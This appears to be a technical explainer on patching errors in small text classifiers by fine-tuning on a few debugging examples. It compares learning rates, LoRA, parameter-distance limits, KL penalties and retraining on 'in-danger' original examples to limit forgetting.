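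$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^{\top}\, g_i$$

The matrix $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ has a row for each logit and a column for each parameter, and its entries give the rate at which that logit changes with that parameter. The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of $x_i$. For a small step, the logits of $x_j$ then change by approximately

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\,\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\Theta(x_j,x_i)\,g_i, \qquad \Theta(x_j,x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^{\top}$$

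The same formula holds for $x_i$ itself, with $\Theta(x_i,x_i)$ in place of $\Theta(x_j,x_i)$. Solving that version for $-\eta\,g_i$ and substituting gives

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \Theta(x_j,x_i)\,\Theta^{-1}(x_i,x_i)\,\Delta f(x_i)$$

So the change on $x_j$ is the change on $x_i$ multiplied by a matrix that measures how much the two inputs depend on the same parameters. For a classifier with three labels, each $\Theta$ is only a 3 × 3 matrix.

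Suppose a model has one logit and two parameters. If the logit's gradient is $(1,2)$ on the corrected example and $(1,0)$ on the other, then $\Theta(x_j,x_i) = 1$ and $\Theta(x_i,x_i) = 5$. Training on the corrected example therefore changes the logit on the other example by one fifth as much. The logit on the other example would not change if the two gradients were at right angles, but they are unlikely to be exactly so in a model with 110 million shared parameters.

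Jin and Ren give an example from FLAN-T5, a language model that writes its answer as text and so has a logit for every word in its vocabulary. The model had to pick which of four options is not a type of research that could be used for evaluation. It chose "Media Release", but the dataset's answer was "Behavior study". (The dataset may well be wrong, since a media release isn't research, but the mechanism is the same.) Training raised the logit of "Behavior" from −2.56 to −1.72 and lowered that of "Media" from −2.03 to −2.18, which changed the answer.

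After this correction, the model got a different kind of question wrong. It had previously judged "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" to be duplicates, and now it answered "not duplicates". The logits of the two competing first words moved as follows:

| Word | On the research question | Change | On the weight-loss pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | −6.05 → −9.43 | −3.38 | −2.30 → −2.56 | −0.26 |
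| "Duplicates" | −6.24 → −10.02 | −3.78 | −2.23 → −2.63 | −0.40 |

These large drops were harmless on the research question because neither word was ever a likely answer to it. About a tenth of each drop carried over to the weight-loss pair, where the two words were almost tied, and "duplicates" went from leading by 0.07 to trailing by 0.07.

The proportions matter as well as the size. If exactly a tenth of each change had carried over, the lead would have shrunk by only 0.04 and the answer would have stayed the same. Instead, 7.7% of the drop carried over for "not" and 10.6% for "duplicates", which no one could have predicted from reading the two questions.

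Training on the failing examples is most likely to break predictions where the top two labels had nearly equal scores. This may be why it harmed the inference classifier most. That classifier's accuracy on ordinary pairs was 83.8%, so it probably had more of these near-ties than the other two classifiers.

The formula is an approximation that assumes one small, plain gradient step. Jin and Ren took 30 steps per correction, and Adam's rescaling invalidates the derivation even for a single step. When they trained only the output layer, $\Theta$ was easy to compute, and the formula predicted, with an F1 of about 0.7, which examples the model would start getting wrong. When they trained more of the model, $\Theta$ required too much computation. A simplified, learned version of $\Theta$ worked on another model, BART0, but not on FLAN-T5, the model in their example.

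### Why the logits of absent answers fall

The formula doesn't explain why "not" and "duplicates" fell so far on a question about research methods. A likely reason comes from Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of a possible answer $y'$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial l_{y'}} = p_\theta(x,y') - \mathbf{1}[y'=y]$$

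where the last term is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. An answer that is never correct in the new data always has a positive gradient, so every step pushes its logit down. With plain gradient steps, the push would fade as the answer's probability approached zero. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so a tiny but consistent push can become a full-sized step.

Han and colleagues tested this on language models that they trained further on Korean text. They froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly to words that are rare in the new text. In five of six settings, this prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned.

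A classifier fix can have the same gap. If all ten debugging examples are non-entailed, "entailment" is never the right answer, so each example pushes the logit for that label down at every step. That would produce the shift towards a single label suspected above. But Han and colleagues trained on millions of words, and nobody has checked whether the effect is large within three steps.

The damage from such a short fix is probably shallow. According to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a model's outputs adapt quickly to narrow new data, while its internal representations drift slowly. After the outputs have changed but before the representations have drifted far, the model no longer shows some of its old abilities but still has most of what they depend on. A classifier is presumably at that stage after three training steps.

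### Learning rate and stopping point

Malon and colleagues kept the default training settings, so their results leave open how much of the 3.4-point loss a lower learning rate would have saved. It could be a good deal. Jin and Ren fixed a series of errors in FLAN-T5, one after another, at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Corrected errors still right at the end | Relative loss of accuracy on earlier tasks |
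|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.00001 | 82.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.000002 | 81.1% | 1.8% |

The highest learning rate corrected the fewest errors and caused the most forgetting, because later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Of the other two rates, one corrected slightly fewer errors than the other but nearly halved the forgetting.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a seven-billion-parameter model trained to use software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches ended 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a collection of earlier tasks. Most of the forgetting affected tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as code or mathematics. Performance on multiple-choice tests held up better, which is mildly encouraging for classifiers.

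Stopping sooner is not a substitute for a lower learning rate. Forgetting began early in Joshi and colleagues' runs, so fewer epochs would not have prevented it. Neither the distance the parameters had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones, so maintainers have to measure original accuracy directly.

Low learning rates need many more steps, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out, but with ten examples each step takes very little time, so a team can try several rates. Joshi and colleagues suggest a binary search that tries a lower rate if accuracy on earlier tasks drops by more than two points, and a higher one otherwise. This took four runs per task instead of 21, and found the best setting on two tasks out of three. The two-point limit suits a model learning a whole new skill, but it should be far stricter for a rare phenomenon.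 The examples used to choose the rate can't also serve as the final test.

The classifier should train on all the debugging examples together. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, taught a language model 1,000 changed facts. The model knew 75.3% of them at the end when they trained on one fact at a time until it was learned, and 99.7% when they made repeated passes over the whole set. Intensive fine-tuning already makes repeated passes over the whole set, but a team that patches each error report as it arrives trains on the examples one at a time.

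### Which weights to train

Intensive fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. An attention matrix in the base version of BERT has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they have 12,288 entries.

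The results most favourable to LoRA come from BERT classifiers. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained them on four tasks in a row. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned models finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods. LoRA usually needs a higher one, so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

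Training only some of the layers is another option, but in Pandey's runs it helped only when very little remained trainable. Training the last two of BERT's twelve layers still lowered scores on earlier tasks by 14.8 points, and training only the last one lowered them by 13.2. Training only the small output layers on top lowered them by 3.1, about the same as LoRA in that comparison. But an output layer can only reweight what the frozen layers compute. If those layers represent "before 10pm" and "after 10pm" almost identically, no change to the output layer will separate them reliably.

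Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, dispute that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two language models at a range of learning rates and saved versions during training. When they used the same optimizer as in pretraining, they could find, for any LoRA version, a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. LoRA forgot less only when they compared each method at the single rate that was best for learning. BERT was pretrained with Adam, so Malon and colleagues' optimizer also matches the one used in pretraining.

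In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and five other methods that train few parameters, and found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. This result is a reason to prefer LoRA to its variants, but not to full fine-tuning. A model trained with plain LoRA still lost substantial accuracy on its original domain in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025).

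Jin and Ren's tests of single corrections are closer to a ten-example fix. Correcting one error in FLAN-T5 reduced its accuracy on earlier tasks by 0.15% with full fine-tuning and 0.10% with LoRA, a negligible difference. Full fine-tuning of BART0 on one error reduced it by 8.0%, so the model and its training settings mattered far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Over a series of corrections, FLAN-T5 lost more accuracy with LoRA (5.5%) than with full fine-tuning (3.3%). Jin and Ren mention that the LoRA runs may have used larger learning rates.

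For a classifier as small as BERT, it makes sense to try both methods at several learning rates each, then compare original accuracy among the runs that fix the phenomenon equally well. Comparing them at a single shared rate would mostly show which method suits that rate.

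## Limiting how far the updated model may move

A low learning rate only indirectly limits how much a fix changes the model. Researchers have also tried setting explicit limits on that change while the model learns new examples. Some of these limits apply to the change in the model's parameters, which takes little compute to check, and others to the change in its predictions, which is closer to what the maintainers care about.

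### Bounding the change in the parameters

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, wanted to change a few facts that a language model had memorized without disturbing the rest. Ideally, they would have limited the damage directly. In the notation used here, with $c$ as the largest acceptable rise in the average loss on the original data, the problem is:

$$\min_{\theta'} \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X'} \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta')-\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\bigr)\le c$$

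Checking this condition means running the model on the whole original training set after every step, which for MNLI is 392,702 pairs. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a condition that needs no data at all. The loss changes smoothly with the parameters, so it cannot rise much if they stay close to their old values:

$$\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert \le \delta$$

They measured closeness with two norms. The $L^2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. The $L^\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single parameter.

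Enforcing either limit takes one extra operation, called projection. If an Adam step takes the parameters to a point $\tilde\theta$ outside the limit, projection moves them back to the nearest point inside it:

$$L^2:\ \theta + (\tilde\theta-\theta)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert_2},\,1\right) \qquad L^\infty:\ \theta+\min\bigl(\max(\tilde\theta-\theta,\,-\delta),\,\delta\bigr)$$

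Suppose a model's two parameters have moved by 0.3 and 0.4, and the limit $\delta$ is 0.1. The $L^2$ projection shrinks both changes by the same factor, to 0.06 and 0.08. The $L^\infty$ projection caps each change at 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues found the $L^\infty$ limit more stable. They first trained BERT on 34,039 facts written as fill-in-the-blank questions, until it got 50.5% of them right. Then they changed 32 of the facts, such as a dancer's birthplace. When they trained only the last of BERT's twelve layers with no limit, the model gave the new answer for 82.5% of the changed facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to 1.1%. With a limit, the figures were 77.8% and 43.4%.

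The choice of $\delta$ mattered a great deal. The following results are for a BERT model without the extra training on facts, which started at 28.9%, and for changes to its first layer only:

| Limit $\delta$ ($L^\infty$) | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 0.3% |

Zhu and colleagues picked the $\delta$ with the best average of the two accuracies, which gives 32 changed facts as much weight as 34,000 unchanged ones. A maintainer correcting errors on a rare phenomenon would pick a much tighter limit. The limit also protected the unchanged facts less as the number of changes grew. With 512 changed facts, training a single layer left accuracy on the unchanged facts at 21.1% at best, down from 50.5%.

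### Weighting parameters by importance

A plain distance treats every parameter alike, although some affect the original predictions far more than others. An appendix by Zhu and colleagues shows what this leaves out. After training, the model sits near a minimum of the original loss, where the slope is about zero. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the rise in loss therefore depends on the curvature $H$:

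$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\Delta\theta_i\,\Delta\theta_j \le c$$

The $L^2$ limit is what remains of this if all parameters have the same curvature and no two of them interact.

*Elastic weight consolidation*, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a separate curvature for each parameter and drops only the interactions. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new examples:

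$$\mathcal{L}(X';\theta') + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2$$

The importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to parameter $i$, over the original data. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Moving a parameter with an importance of 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as moving one with an importance of 1 by the same amount. The team computes the importances once and can then apply the penalty without the original data.

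*Memory-aware synapses*, from 2018, measures importance by how strongly a parameter affects the size of the model's output vector $f(x)$:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert_2^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

No labels appear in this formula, so a team that has lost its training set could compute the importances from unlabelled traffic.

Malon and colleagues did not include either method in their comparison, and the indirect evidence for them is weak. Zhu and colleagues tried an approximate Fisher weighting, computed in batches of 128, which did no better than the plain $L^\infty$ limit. Researchers designed these penalties mainly for models that learn a long series of tasks, where the old data may no longer be available.

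### Bounding the change in the predictions

Even a well-weighted parameter distance is only a proxy for what matters, the change in the model's output. For example, if an input's logit has gradient $(1,2)$ with respect to two parameters, changing them by $(0.2,-0.1)$ leaves the logit unchanged, but changing them by $(0.1,0.2)$, the same distance, raises it by 0.5. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) made this objection to Zhu and colleagues' method and proposed limiting the change in the predictions instead.

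The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the old model's probabilities with the new model's. Malon and colleagues turned the idea into a penalty on examples from the original training set:

$$\mathcal{L}(X';\theta') + \lambda\sum_{x\in X} D(x), \qquad D(x) = \sum_{k} p_\theta(x,k)\,\bigl(\log p_\theta(x,k)-\log p_{\theta'}(x,k)\bigr)$$

The divergence $D(x)$ compares the two models' predictions across all possible labels for an input $x$, and is zero when they agree exactly. For very small changes, it reduces to the curvature formula above with the full Fisher information in place of $H$, which is why elastic weight consolidation can serve as an approximation that needs less computation.

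KL divergence doesn't reliably track accuracy, because it measures changes in probability, while accuracy depends on the predicted label. A drop in a prediction's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a divergence of 0.18 but leaves the label the same, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label and gives a divergence of only 0.0008. As Jin and Ren's weight-loss example showed, predictions near a tie are the most likely to change label. The penalty also doesn't use the correct labels $y$, so it discourages changes to the old model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

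De Cao and colleagues did not apply their limit during each fix. They trained a second network, a *hypernetwork*, to produce fixes. Given an input, the model's current answer and the desired answer, it computes a change for each weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\cdot\bigl(\hat\alpha\odot\nabla_W\mathcal{L}+\hat\beta\bigr)$$

The method rescales each entry of the ordinary gradient by a mask $\hat\alpha$, adds an offset $\hat\beta$, and multiplies the result by a gate $\sigma(\eta)$ between 0 and 1 (here $\eta$ is another output of the hypernetwork, not the learning rate). The hypernetwork learns from many practice edits by minimizing the loss on the desired answer while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a margin. The margin shrinks by a fifth whenever more than 90% of edits succeed.

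They tested it on a BERT classifier that labels factual claims true or false, with edits that simply flipped the label of one claim:

| Method | Edits that succeeded | Other predictions kept | Paraphrases that changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 87.0% | 95.6% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 99.4% | 42.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues' limit, all layers | 100% | 94.1% | 83.3% |
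| Hypernetwork with $L^2$ limit | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.0% |
| Hypernetwork with KL limit | 98.8% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| The same, trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 98.6% | 95.3% |

Replacing the KL limit with an $L^2$ limit made the hypernetwork perform much worse, which is strong evidence that closeness in parameters does not guarantee closeness in behaviour. Parameter limits can still help, though. When De Cao and colleagues tuned Zhu and colleagues' limit, only 6% of other predictions changed, down from 13%, but results on paraphrases were somewhat worse. The errors that remained under the KL limit were mostly near-ties, as expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip a near-tied prediction.

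The hypernetwork makes one edit quickly, but it needs training first and takes a single example as input. Malon and colleagues judged it less suited to ten examples of one phenomenon and used the simpler penalty. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) reports that the hypernetwork also did badly at editing a model that generates text, possibly because De Cao and colleagues build the mask and the offset from pairs of vectors to keep the hypernetwork small.

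Later fact editors have moved towards rewriting selected weights directly or storing corrections outside the model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists these as two separate families, alongside constrained fine-tuning and learned editors. The KL limit remains in use, for example in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), which describes an editor that replaces a language model's internal representation of a person or thing. The editor's training penalizes KL divergence on unrelated inputs.

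### The 2022 comparison

Malon and colleagues ran all three limits on their 13 suites, with the same stopping rule as intensive fine-tuning. They set $\delta$ to 0.1 for both norms and $\lambda$ to 10. The averages for each task are as follows, with debugging accuracy first and original accuracy second:

| Limit | Inference (5 suites) | Duplicates (5 suites) | Sentiment (3 suites) |
|---|---|---|---|
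| Before the fix | 0.3% / 83.8% | 0.3% / 91.3% | 61.9% / 92.5% |
| None | 98.6% / 81.2% | 89.4% / 91.0% | 82.1% / 91.5% |
| $L^2$ | 98.6% / 81.6% | 89.2% / 91.0% | 82.0% / 91.6% |
| $L^\infty$ | 98.7% / 81.2% | 89.2% / 91.0% | 82.0% / 91.6% |
| KL | 100% / 82.3% | 100% / 90.8% | 79.2% / 91.7% |

Training with the KL penalty reached 100% debugging accuracy on all ten inference and duplicate-question suites. The largest gain was on questions about the order of two actions, where training without a limit had reached 73.1%. Malon and colleagues conclude that including ordinary examples helps a fix generalize, even to other cases of the phenomenon being corrected.

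The sentiment results make that less certain. On the two suites that contain both positive and negative sentences, the KL penalty did worse than no limit. On the suite that contrasts the writer's opinion with other people's, debugging accuracy fell to 53.8%, below the unrepaired model's 61.6%. All eleven suites on which the penalty reached 100% have a single label, so the suspected shift towards one label could explain some of that success.

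With the KL penalty, original accuracy on the inference task was between 82.0% and 82.6%, down from 83.8% before the fix. Compared with no limit, the penalty improved original accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points on four suites and reduced it by 0.3 points on the passive suite. For the past-participle fix to break even, the sentences it targets would have to make up about 1.8% of traffic with the penalty, rather than 3.3% without it, which is still far more than their likely share. On duplicate questions, the penalty slightly lowered original accuracy on every suite.

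Malon and colleagues suspect that the penalty lags because it draws its original examples at random, and the small sample size supports this. They paired each batch of debugging examples with an equally large batch of original ones, so with ten debugging examples and at most three passes, the penalty covered no more than about 30 original examples. If a fix breaks 4% of the original predictions, a random sample of 30 will include about one of the broken ones.

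Timing may be another reason. Before the first step, the old and new models are identical, so the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. Apart from noise from dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), the original examples therefore have no effect on the first step. The penalty can only undo the harm afterwards, and these runs had at most two more passes. Elastic weight consolidation would have the same problem.

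### Whether the parameter limits had any effect

The parameter limits made so little difference that they may never have taken effect. The following calculation is not in Malon and colleagues' paper. They released their data but no training script, and say only that they used the default training parameters of a standard software library. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, in a later version than they used, gives the default learning rate as 0.00005.

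As explained earlier, Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give a worst-case bound, which occurs when a parameter's gradient has been zero until the current step. With the default settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, it is

$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}} \approx 3.16\,\eta$$

Three steps at the default rate therefore move a parameter by about 0.00015, and by less than 0.0005 in the worst case. The $L^\infty$ limit was 0.1, at least 200 times larger, so it could not have constrained the update at anything like normal settings. Reaching it in three ordinary steps would require a learning rate of about 0.033, more than 600 times the default.

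If so, the $L^\infty$ runs repeated training without a limit, and the differences between the two show how much results vary by chance. Original accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points, but debugging accuracy differed by up to 5.7 points (81.9% and 87.6% on the general active-passive suite). Other gaps of that size in the study could also be due to chance. The KL penalty's gain of 27 points on the order-of-actions suite is much larger.

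For the $L^2$ limit, the same calculation gives the opposite answer. If 110 million parameters each move by 0.00005, the total distance is

$$0.00005\times\sqrt{110{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.52$$

A limit of 0.1 should therefore have cut the first step to about a fifth of its length. On the inference suites, original accuracy was indeed up to 0.6 points higher than without a limit. But on all eight sentiment and duplicate-question suites, the $L^2$ and $L^\infty$ results are identical to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if one limit cut steps to a fifth of their length and the other had no effect.

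One possible explanation is that the code applied the $L^2$ limit to each weight matrix separately. An attention matrix with 589,824 entries moves about 0.04 per step, and the largest matrices inside BERT's layers move less than 0.08, so a run that ended after one step would not have reached the limit. This is a guess that can't be confirmed without the training code.

The value 0.1 is puzzling because Malon and colleagues say they took it from Zhu and colleagues, who tuned $\delta$ for each setting and list values from 0.001 to 0.004. Those values suited much longer training, such as ten epochs of 112 steps in the experiment with 512 facts. Even 0.001 would have been too loose for a three-step fix. De Cao and colleagues searched from 0.001 down to 0.00001, and only the lower part of that range would have had an effect here.

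However, a tighter limit might not have added much to the maintainers' options. On Adam's first step, nearly every parameter moves by the learning rate, so capping each change at $\delta$ gives almost the same result as using a learning rate of $\delta$. The $L^2$ projection shrinks all changes by the same factor, which also amounts to lowering the learning rate (to about 0.00001 for a limit of 0.1). In a fix of one to three steps, trying several learning rates therefore has much the same effect as trying several limits. The comparison provides almost no evidence about well-chosen parameter limits, and it tests the KL penalty at only one strength.

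### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

More recent work gives further reason to monitor predictions rather than parameters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, only to tell odd from even. They repeated this about 500 times for each training method and compared the loss of accuracy on clothing with several measures of change.

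The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the digits, the new task, which explained 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, with the highest figure coming from weighting each change by its Fisher information. In a language model with three billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by choosing the training labels themselves, which they could do because any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. When they chose the correct labels closest to the old model's predictions, the network forgot less than with any other method they tested, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own sampled answers.

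*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship. Across several language models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The study estimated divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may be part of the reason the correlation was weaker.

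Neither study tests Malon and colleagues' penalty, which measures divergence on the original data. Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a predictor that needs no old data, because nobody can list everything a general language model could do before the update. The maintainers of a classifier usually still have its training set and can measure the damage on it directly.

The result supports Malon and colleagues' choice to train on the sum of the neutral and contradiction probabilities, which they made for another reason. Suppose that, for a pair that is not entailed, the old model gives entailment 0.7, neutral 0.2 and contradiction 0.1. Training on the sum pushes the model towards two-thirds neutral and one-third contradiction. Shenfeld and colleagues' analysis shows that this is the correct answer closest to the old model's prediction in KL divergence. Labelling every such pair "neutral" would have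 required a larger change without improving accuracy.

Two-label tasks leave no such freedom, but the KL divergence still depends on where training stops. The correct label for the plane sentence began with a probability of 0.12. Raising that to 0.5, where the prediction changes, produces a KL divergence of 0.33 on that sentence. Raising it to 0.99 produces 3.7, about eleven times as much. If the relationship holds for text classifiers, which neither study examined, intensive fine-tuning already limits forgetting somewhat by stopping as soon as every debugging example has the right label.

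## Adding back the original examples that the fix breaks

The KL penalty uses randomly drawn original examples, most of which would have kept their label without it. Malon and colleagues propose finding the original examples that a trial fix breaks, called in-danger examples, and training on them alongside the debugging examples.

### The procedure

1. Make a trial fix. Starting from the old parameters $\theta$, run intensive fine-tuning on the debugging examples $X'$ until the model gets all of them right. The resulting parameters are $\theta_{X'}$.
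2. Shuffle the original training set $X$ and run both models on one example after another. Keep each example that the old model gets right and the trial model gets wrong.
3. Stop when the kept set, $W$, has twice as many examples as $X'$.
4. Discard the trial model and return to $\theta$.
5. Run intensive fine-tuning on $X' \cup W$ until the model gets every example in both sets right.

With ten debugging examples, the last step trains on 30 examples. All 30 fit in one batch, so each pass is probably a single Adam step, as in the trial fix. Malon and colleagues don't explain the factor of two and report no other ratio.

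Unlike the KL penalty, in-danger examples influence training from the first step. Suppose the old model gives the correct label of an in-danger example a probability of 0.55. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's logit is $0.55 - 1 = -0.45$, so the example pushes the logit up on the first step. Adam rescales the gradient, so on that step the combined gradient of the 30 examples determines only the direction in which each parameter moves, not how far. If the two sets' gradients for a parameter have opposite signs and the in-danger examples' gradient is larger in magnitude, the parameter moves in the opposite direction from the trial fix.

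### How far the search has to go

Let $q$ be the share of $X$ that the old model gets right and the trial model gets wrong. In a random order, one such example turns up every $1/q$ examples on average, so the expected length of the search is

$$\mathbb{E}[n] = \frac{2\,|X'|}{q}$$

The formula does not include the size of $X$, so with the same $q$, the search would take as long in 400,000 examples as in 40 million. The value of $q$ depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap, since it is the old model's accuracy minus the share of examples that both models get right.

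On the "if" suite, the old model scored 83.8% on ordinary pairs and the trial model 81.3%. If the trial model was right only where the old one was, $q$ is 2.5%, and finding 20 examples takes about 800 tries. If the two models' errors were unrelated, $q$ would be $0.838 \times 0.187$, or 15.7%, and about 130 tries would do. Two models only a few training steps apart make mostly the same errors, so the first figure should be closer. (These are accuracies on test data. Models make fewer errors on the data they trained on, which lengthens the search.)

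For duplicate questions, Malon and colleagues found their 20 in-danger examples after searching a sixtieth of the training set, or about 6,000 of its 364,000 pairs. That rate of one per 300 is consistent with the trial fixes lowering original accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The longest search, for the sentiment suite on distant negation, covered a fifth of the training set, or about 13,500 of 67,000 examples. The search runs the models without computing gradients, and it took under three seconds on the "if" suite.

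If a trial fix breaks almost no original examples, the search for them would take very long. A maintainer could limit the search, since there would be little damage to prevent.

### One suite in detail

After the trial fix for the "if" suite, which used ten examples, the model classified all 990 held-out pairs correctly, but its accuracy on MNLI's validation set fell from 83.8% to 81.3%. That set has 9,815 pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data, so the drop means about 245 more errors.

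After collecting 20 in-danger pairs, Malon and colleagues trained the old model on all 30 examples. It again got every held-out "if" pair right, and its accuracy on the original task was 84.1%. That is 0.3 points (about 29 pairs) higher than before any fix, a difference that could easily be chance.

Twenty examples protected some 245 others, so the trial fix probably broke many of them for a common reason that a few examples could counteract. That reason may be the shift towards "not entailed" suspected earlier. Such a shift would mostly break pairs whose correct label is "entailment", so $W$ would mostly contain pairs with that label, which the debugging examples lack. Malon and colleagues don't report which labels $W$ contained, so this is a guess.

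### Results on all 13 suites

The table below compares training on the debugging examples alone with training on both sets. Before any fix, original accuracy was 83.8% for inference, 91.3% for duplicate questions and 92.5% for sentiment.

| Task | Suite | Debugging accuracy, alone → with in-danger examples | Original accuracy, alone → with in-danger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "If" clause | 100% → 100% | 81.3% → 84.1% |
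| Inference | Past participle | 100% → 92.6% | 80.4% → 83.5% |
| Inference | Clauses joined by "or" | 100% → 100% | 80.7% → 83.6% |
| Inference | Passive | 92.9% → 99.4% | 82.7% → 83.2% |
| Inference | Noun phrase or clause | 100% → 93.9% | 81.1% → 84.2% |
| Duplicates | Order of two actions | 73.1% → 73.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% |
| Duplicates | "Or" against "and" | 100% → 99.4% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Duplicates | Before or after a life change | 100% → 100% | 91.0% → 91.3% |
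| Duplicates | Active and passive, people | 92.2% → 99.3% | 91.0% → 91.1% |
| Duplicates | Active and passive, general | 81.9% → 97.5% | 91.0% → 91.2% |
| Sentiment | "Used to, but now" | 86.0% → 87.7% | 91.4% → 91.9% |
| Sentiment | Negation at a distance | 100% → 100% | 91.7% → 91.3% |
| Sentiment | The writer's opinion against others' | 60.2% → 77.7% | 91.5% → 88.5% |

Malon and colleagues compared five fast methods: debugging examples alone, the two parameter limits, the KL penalty and the in-danger method. The in-danger method had the best original accuracy on 11 of the 13 suites, including a tie with three other methods on the suite about the order of two actions. It had the best debugging accuracy on six suites, tying on four of them. The KL penalty had the best debugging accuracy more often, but the best original accuracy on only one suite.

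The gain is clearest on the inference task, where the other methods lowered original accuracy the most. Original accuracy averaged 83.7% with in-danger examples and 82.3% with the KL penalty, while debugging accuracy averaged 97.2% and 100%, respectively. With in-danger examples, the past-participle fix breaks even when past-participle sentences make up 0.3% of traffic, compared with 1.8% for the KL penalty and 3.3% for the debugging examples alone.

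These results also make it less likely that the inference fixes worked only by making the model favour one label. A general shift towards "not entailed" would have lowered original accuracy, which hardly changed. The classifier must have learned something about the constructions, even if it only learned to recognise their templates.

Like the KL penalty, the in-danger examples sometimes improved debugging accuracy, by 15.6 points on the general active-passive suite, but it fell by six or seven points on the past-participle and noun-phrase suites. For the order of two actions, both accuracies match those of the trial fix to three decimal places even though the training set was different, which may be a copying error.

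On the sentiment suite about the writer's opinion, the in-danger method raised debugging accuracy far more than any other fast method, but original accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88.5%, three points lower than with no protection. By the break-even rule, the fix is worthwhile only if sentences like the suite's make up at least about a fifth of the traffic. The method also had the lowest original accuracy of the five on the distant-negation suite.

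Malon and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the training data may be a cause. Most SST-2 training examples are sentence fragments, while the validation set consists of whole sentences, so protecting a few fragments may do little for performance on whole sentences. The long search on the distant-negation suite also suggests that in-danger examples are rare in this data. The ones it found may be unusual or even mislabelled, and the stopping rule makes the model fit all of them. A maintainer can at least read the 20 examples before training on them.

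### Five, ten and twenty examples

The runs described earlier, with eight draws each of five, ten and twenty "if" examples, also tested the in-danger method. Five examples were too few for this method too, but with ten or twenty it did significantly better on both debugging and original accuracy than training on the debugging examples alone. The result for ten also shows that the table overstates how well the simpler method works. The simpler method reached 100% in the table, but some of the eight draws must have fallen short of that if the in-danger method beat it on average.

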